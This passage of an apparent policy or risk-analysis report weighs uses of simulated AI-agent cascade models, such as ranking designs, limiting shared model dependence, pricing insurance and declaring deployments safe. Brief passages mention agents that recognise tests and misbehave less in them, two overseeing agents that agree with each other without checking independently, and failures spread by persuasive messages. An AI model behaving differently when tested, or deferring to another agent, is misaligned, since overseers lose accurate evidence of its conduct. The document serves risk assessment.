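The reverse version should be more practical with AI agents than with people. The Bank of England's exercises with real firms take a year or more, which allows only a few rounds. Anand and colleagues needed only 2,250 requests to a language model for their basic experiment, which tested 30 investors at 25 values of $\theta$ and repeated each test three times. A larger search is still expensive. If 1,000 agents each make 20 decisions in each of 1,000 runs, that is 20 million requests, or $200,000 at one cent each. Letting the search choose the order of events, as in adaptive stress testing, could require many more runs. An analyst could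 save money by using simple rules for most of the search and language models only for the runs closest to the failure threshold.

The simulated agents should match the ones that firms use, including their instructions and permissions. A supervisor would have to collect these details from the firms, along with which other agents each agent can contact. Agents can herd just by watching the same prices, but the simulation must let them read each other's messages for a failure to spread by persuasion.

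## Whether failure search is the right use of AI-agent cascade models

An analyst with a model of 1,000 AI agents could use it to search for failures, forecast losses, or only draw general lessons. Each use has defenders, and some researchers give reasons to distrust even searching for failures.

### The case for searching

Nagaraj and Lee come closest to making this case in published work. They want analysts to define the bad states and measure how exposed a population of agents is to them, instead of predicting harm from that population. There are few past cases, and because attackers adapt, last year's failure rate is weak evidence of this year's.

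The agents themselves change quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would be eight times as long after a year. A single loss figure would also have to combine harms that have no common unit.

The same problems can also put the failure boundary in the wrong place. In the earlier example with two channels of spread, each agent had four technical contacts and five message contacts. If a failure passes along any contact 10 percent of the time, the branching ratio is 0.9 and cascades die out. An update that gives each agent two more technical contacts raises the ratio to 1.1, and cascades can grow. A boundary calculated before the update is then out of date, just as a forecast would be.

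But operators can express a boundary in terms of things they control. The earlier limit of two contacts of each kind stops cascades as long as the two chances of passing on a failure add up to less than 50 percent. The highest values in the earlier ranges add up to 45 percent, so a slightly more persuasive attacker could defeat the limit. A limit of one contact of each kind would work for any total below 100 percent. Operators can also recount contacts after every update.

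Harms that can't be measured on a common scale are still a problem for failure search. Someone has to decide how many leaked records count as a failure, but at least everyone can see that decision and argue about it.

### The case that forecasts will come

Analysts can copy AI agents, rerun them under the same conditions and log everything they do, which no supervisor can do with banks. At the costs worked out earlier, an analyst could run 3,000 simulated days for $600,000. If none ended in failure, the chance of failure in the simulation would probably be below 0.1 percent a day.

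*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that AI companies' safety frameworks mostly measure what a model can do, which is only the source of a risk. Its six-step method splits each scenario into how often a sequence of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm it would do. The paper applies the method to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

One claimed advantage of numerical loss forecasts is that they show where people disagree. Suppose two analysts forecast losses of $2 million and $20 million a year from one kind of attack. If both expect 100 attempts a year and $1 million of harm from each success, they must disagree about the chance of success, which is 2 percent for one and 20 percent for the other. They can then design a test to settle the disagreement.

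Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test results in place of the loss records they don't yet have. They point out that nuclear power insurers priced their risks accurately by the 1970s with very little data. They expect insurers to learn faster about agents, because they estimate that a cycle of development, deployment and learning takes about eight months, compared with about 50 years for nuclear plants. But the short cycle also gives insurers less time to use what they learn before the agents change again. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer.

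Trout and colleagues' index of AI incidents roughly doubled every year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the period. Over a similar period, the worst cases went from a chatbot that invented a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. Extrapolating the falling rate would have missed the growth in the largest losses. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

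Rerunning agents also helps only if they behave the same way in tests as in use. Nagaraj and Lee warn that an agent able to recognise a test may behave differently in it, though they don't measure how often this happens. If agents recognised 90 percent of tests and never misbehaved in those, the measured failure rate would be a tenth of the true one, and more runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Even if agents behave normally in a test, the result applies only to the agents, instructions and permissions tested, and companies change all three.

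### How far general lessons go

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives several reasons to accept less than numerical estimates of risk. It finds little research on estimating risk for the most advanced AI. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to rate even on a rough scale, and there is no relevant history for the loss of human control over an AI system. It also warns that simplified risk scores can end a discussion too early.

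Darius and colleagues do not use such scores and regard systemic risks as specific to each domain, so a lesson from electricity markets may not hold for welfare offices. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, so these support the lesson that shared dependence matters, but not a specific estimate of how much.

General lessons are less helpful when they conflict, or when an operator has to decide how much of something to allow. For example, the danger of shared dependence is a reason to use many different models, but varied agents might make a market chaotic, which is a reason to use fewer. An operator can't work out from either lesson whether to use two models or twenty.

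A ranking that holds across every plausible assumption can answer such questions with little extra data. But relying on it requires some confidence in how the model is built, which a sceptic lacks. If two credible models rank the options in opposite orders, an analyst may be able to defend only the general lesson.

### Failures that nobody modelled

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. They argue that nobody can list every possible disaster for advanced AI, and that probabilities mean little without a complete list. A failure search has a similar problem, because it can find only failures that its model can produce.

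Interaction between agents makes such gaps likely. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. Trout and colleagues describe an experiment in which two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. The agents agreed with each other instead of checking independently, which left them overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. A search that counted only agents fooled by the scam would have recorded no failure.

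Forecasters and experts can also overlook a channel, so the risk of missing one is a reason to widen the search rather than abandon it. Carpenter and colleagues propose widening it in rounds. A team writes a detailed disaster scenario, and underwriters who had no part in writing it estimate its probability and cost. The team publishes the result, then writes another.

Their precedent comes from the US terrorism insurance programme, which asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The insurers mainly had to estimate the damage, so the precedent doesn't show that underwriters can also judge how likely such an event is. The evidence that the rounds improve estimates comes from a mathematical model in which nobody forgets a scenario once someone has written it down.

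Nagaraj and Lee suggest comparing two estimates of the same risk. An analyst builds one from each agent's permissions and controls, and projects the other from a few things that are easy to observe across the population. In their model, the two agree only if those observations capture everything that matters, so a gap measures the channel the analyst left out. In practice, one team could leave the same channel out of both estimates and find no gap.

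### Four requests

Which use is right depends on what someone wants to know.

| Request | What the analyst would have to know | Result that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two designs | Which channel passes on failures more easily | A ranking |
| Limit shared dependence | How many agents use each model, and how far failures could spread at worst | A threshold |
| Price insurance | How often losses happen, how large they are, and how many customers suffer them together | A loss forecast |
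| Declare a deployment safe | That no route to a serious failure exists, including routes nobody modelled | None, though evidence can support a narrower claim |

### Choosing between two designs

Suppose one design gives each agent four technical contacts and two message contacts, while another gives each agent two technical contacts and five message contacts. If $q$ is the chance that a failure passes along a technical contact and $p$ the chance that it passes by message, the first design has the lower branching ratio when

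$$4q + 2p < 2q + 5p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < 1.5p$$

The operators therefore need only the ratio of $q$ to $p$. If agents behave unusually well and so make both chances look ten times too small, the ratio and the choice based on it are still right.

The comparison can still be wrong if testing affects the two channels differently. Suppose tests put $q$ at 12 percent and $p$ at 6 percent, which gives the second design the lower ratio, 0.54 against 0.60. If agents are more suspicious of strange messages in a test than at work, and the real $p$ is also 12 percent, the first design has the lower ratio, 0.72 against 0.84. The operators should therefore check whether the ranking stays the same when either chance is doubled. If it doesn't, they could look for a third design, such as one with two contacts of each kind, which has a lower ratio than both whatever the chances are.

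### Setting a limit on shared dependence

Suppose the operators want to prevent any single faulty model from bringing down 200 of their 1,000 agents. If failures don't spread, each model can run at most 199 agents, so the operators need at least six models. If each failed agent initially causes 0.9 further failures on average, 42 failures at the start are enough to bring down 200 agents, as in the earlier table. Each model can then run at most 41 agents, so the operators need at least 25 models.

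They would have trouble finding 25 good models with independent faults, so they should probably reduce contacts first. With one contact of each kind, the branching ratio is at most 0.45 in the ranges used earlier, and nine models are enough. This answer doesn't require an estimate of how often models fail, but it assumes that two never fail at once.

The threat of attack may be a reason to set a stricter limit. Nagaraj and Lee show that sharing a model makes it a more attractive target if an attack costs the same however many agents it reaches. An attack that costs $1 million and earns $5,000 per agent is profitable if it reaches more than 200 agents. One operator can't keep the number of agents sharing a model below 200, because the attacker can also profit from other operators' agents. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of business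 use.

A market-wide limit would therefore have to come from a regulator, or from insurers acting together. Trout and colleagues see some protection in the current market, since most developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps if a model stops working, but not if the model has already caused its agents to send money to the wrong place.

### Pricing insurance

An insurer can't charge a ranking, so it needs a forecast. In a slightly simplified form, the formula from Trout and colleagues is

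$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{cost per incident} \times \text{incidents per task} \times \text{tasks} \times \text{adjustments}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

Insurers would estimate the incident rate from tests under normal conditions, and the worst cost from deliberate attempts to break the system. They would adjust for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers claim at once.

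Suppose a customer's agents carry out a million tasks a year, one task in 100,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim is $40,000. The expected loss is $400,000. With a 20 percent profit margin and a multiplier of 1.5 to account for simultaneous claims, the premium is $750,000. With a multiplier of 3, it is $1.5 million. Tests on one customer's agents could support the $400,000 estimate, but they don't show which multiplier is right.

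*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows how such pricing could be set for each task, using the customer's circumstances and a log of what the agent did. On 25,000 simulated tasks, this reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. With a flat price, customers with little at stake would have overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms would have underpaid by up to $55,000.

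These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the losses came from the researchers' own rules and there are no settled insurance claims for AI agents to check them against. On 5,000 real coding runs, their risk score ranked a bad run above a good one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers also limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, because an unrestricted agent doesn't produce comparable records.

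Cascades are harder to price. Let $q$ now be the yearly chance of a fault in a model that all customers share. Xu and colleagues show that even with a huge number of customers, the average loss per customer still varies from year to year with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{q(1-q)} \times (\text{loss in a year with a shared fault} - \text{loss in an ordinary year})$$

If the fault has a 1 percent chance of occurring in a given year and raises the average loss from $100 to $50,000, the average over all years is $599, but the standard deviation is about $5,000. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites a similar concern from Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon. He thinks insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer, but can't easily price a failure at an AI provider that affects many customers at once.

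Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses that start with the model provider for now. The exclusion is hard to enforce because, without good logs, it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the model or from how the customer set it up. The exclusion also means the policies most likely to be priced soundly will leave out many of the failures that cascade models are used to study.

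A search can still help the insurer decide how much business to accept. If 500 customers with $2 million policies all rely on one model, the insurer could lose $1 billion at once. The insurer can cap that total without knowing how likely the loss is.

### Declaring a deployment safe

Clean runs cannot show that a deployment is safe, however many there are, although one realistic failing run is enough to show that it is unsafe. Reid and colleagues recommend combining evidence from sources including simulations, records of real use and deliberate attacks, and testing in stages that gradually increase the potential for harm.

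A small trial can be misleading if each agent's contacts grow with the population. Suppose every agent reads a shared board, and each failed agent's post has a 0.5 percent chance of persuading any reader. With 100 agents, the branching ratio is about 0.5, so a single failure leads to about two in total, including the first. With 1,000 agents, the ratio is about 5, and nearly all of them could fail. A team that only counted failures in the smaller trial would see nothing alarming. If it measured the ratio with 50 agents and again with 100, it could work out from the doubling that cascades can take off at about 200 agents.

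The operators can honestly declare only that particular tests, run on particular versions of the agents with particular permissions and contacts, found no route to 200 failures. The declaration should lapse when any of these changes. Because models change every few months, the operators would have to repeat the work several times a year.

For some irreversible harms, examining a system's design can support a stronger claim. An agent with no means of making an outside payment can't send one to a thief, however persuasive the message. Nagaraj and Lee favour this kind of prevention. Someone still has to check that the barrier works, since the agents in the July 2026 incident were also supposed to be isolated from each other.
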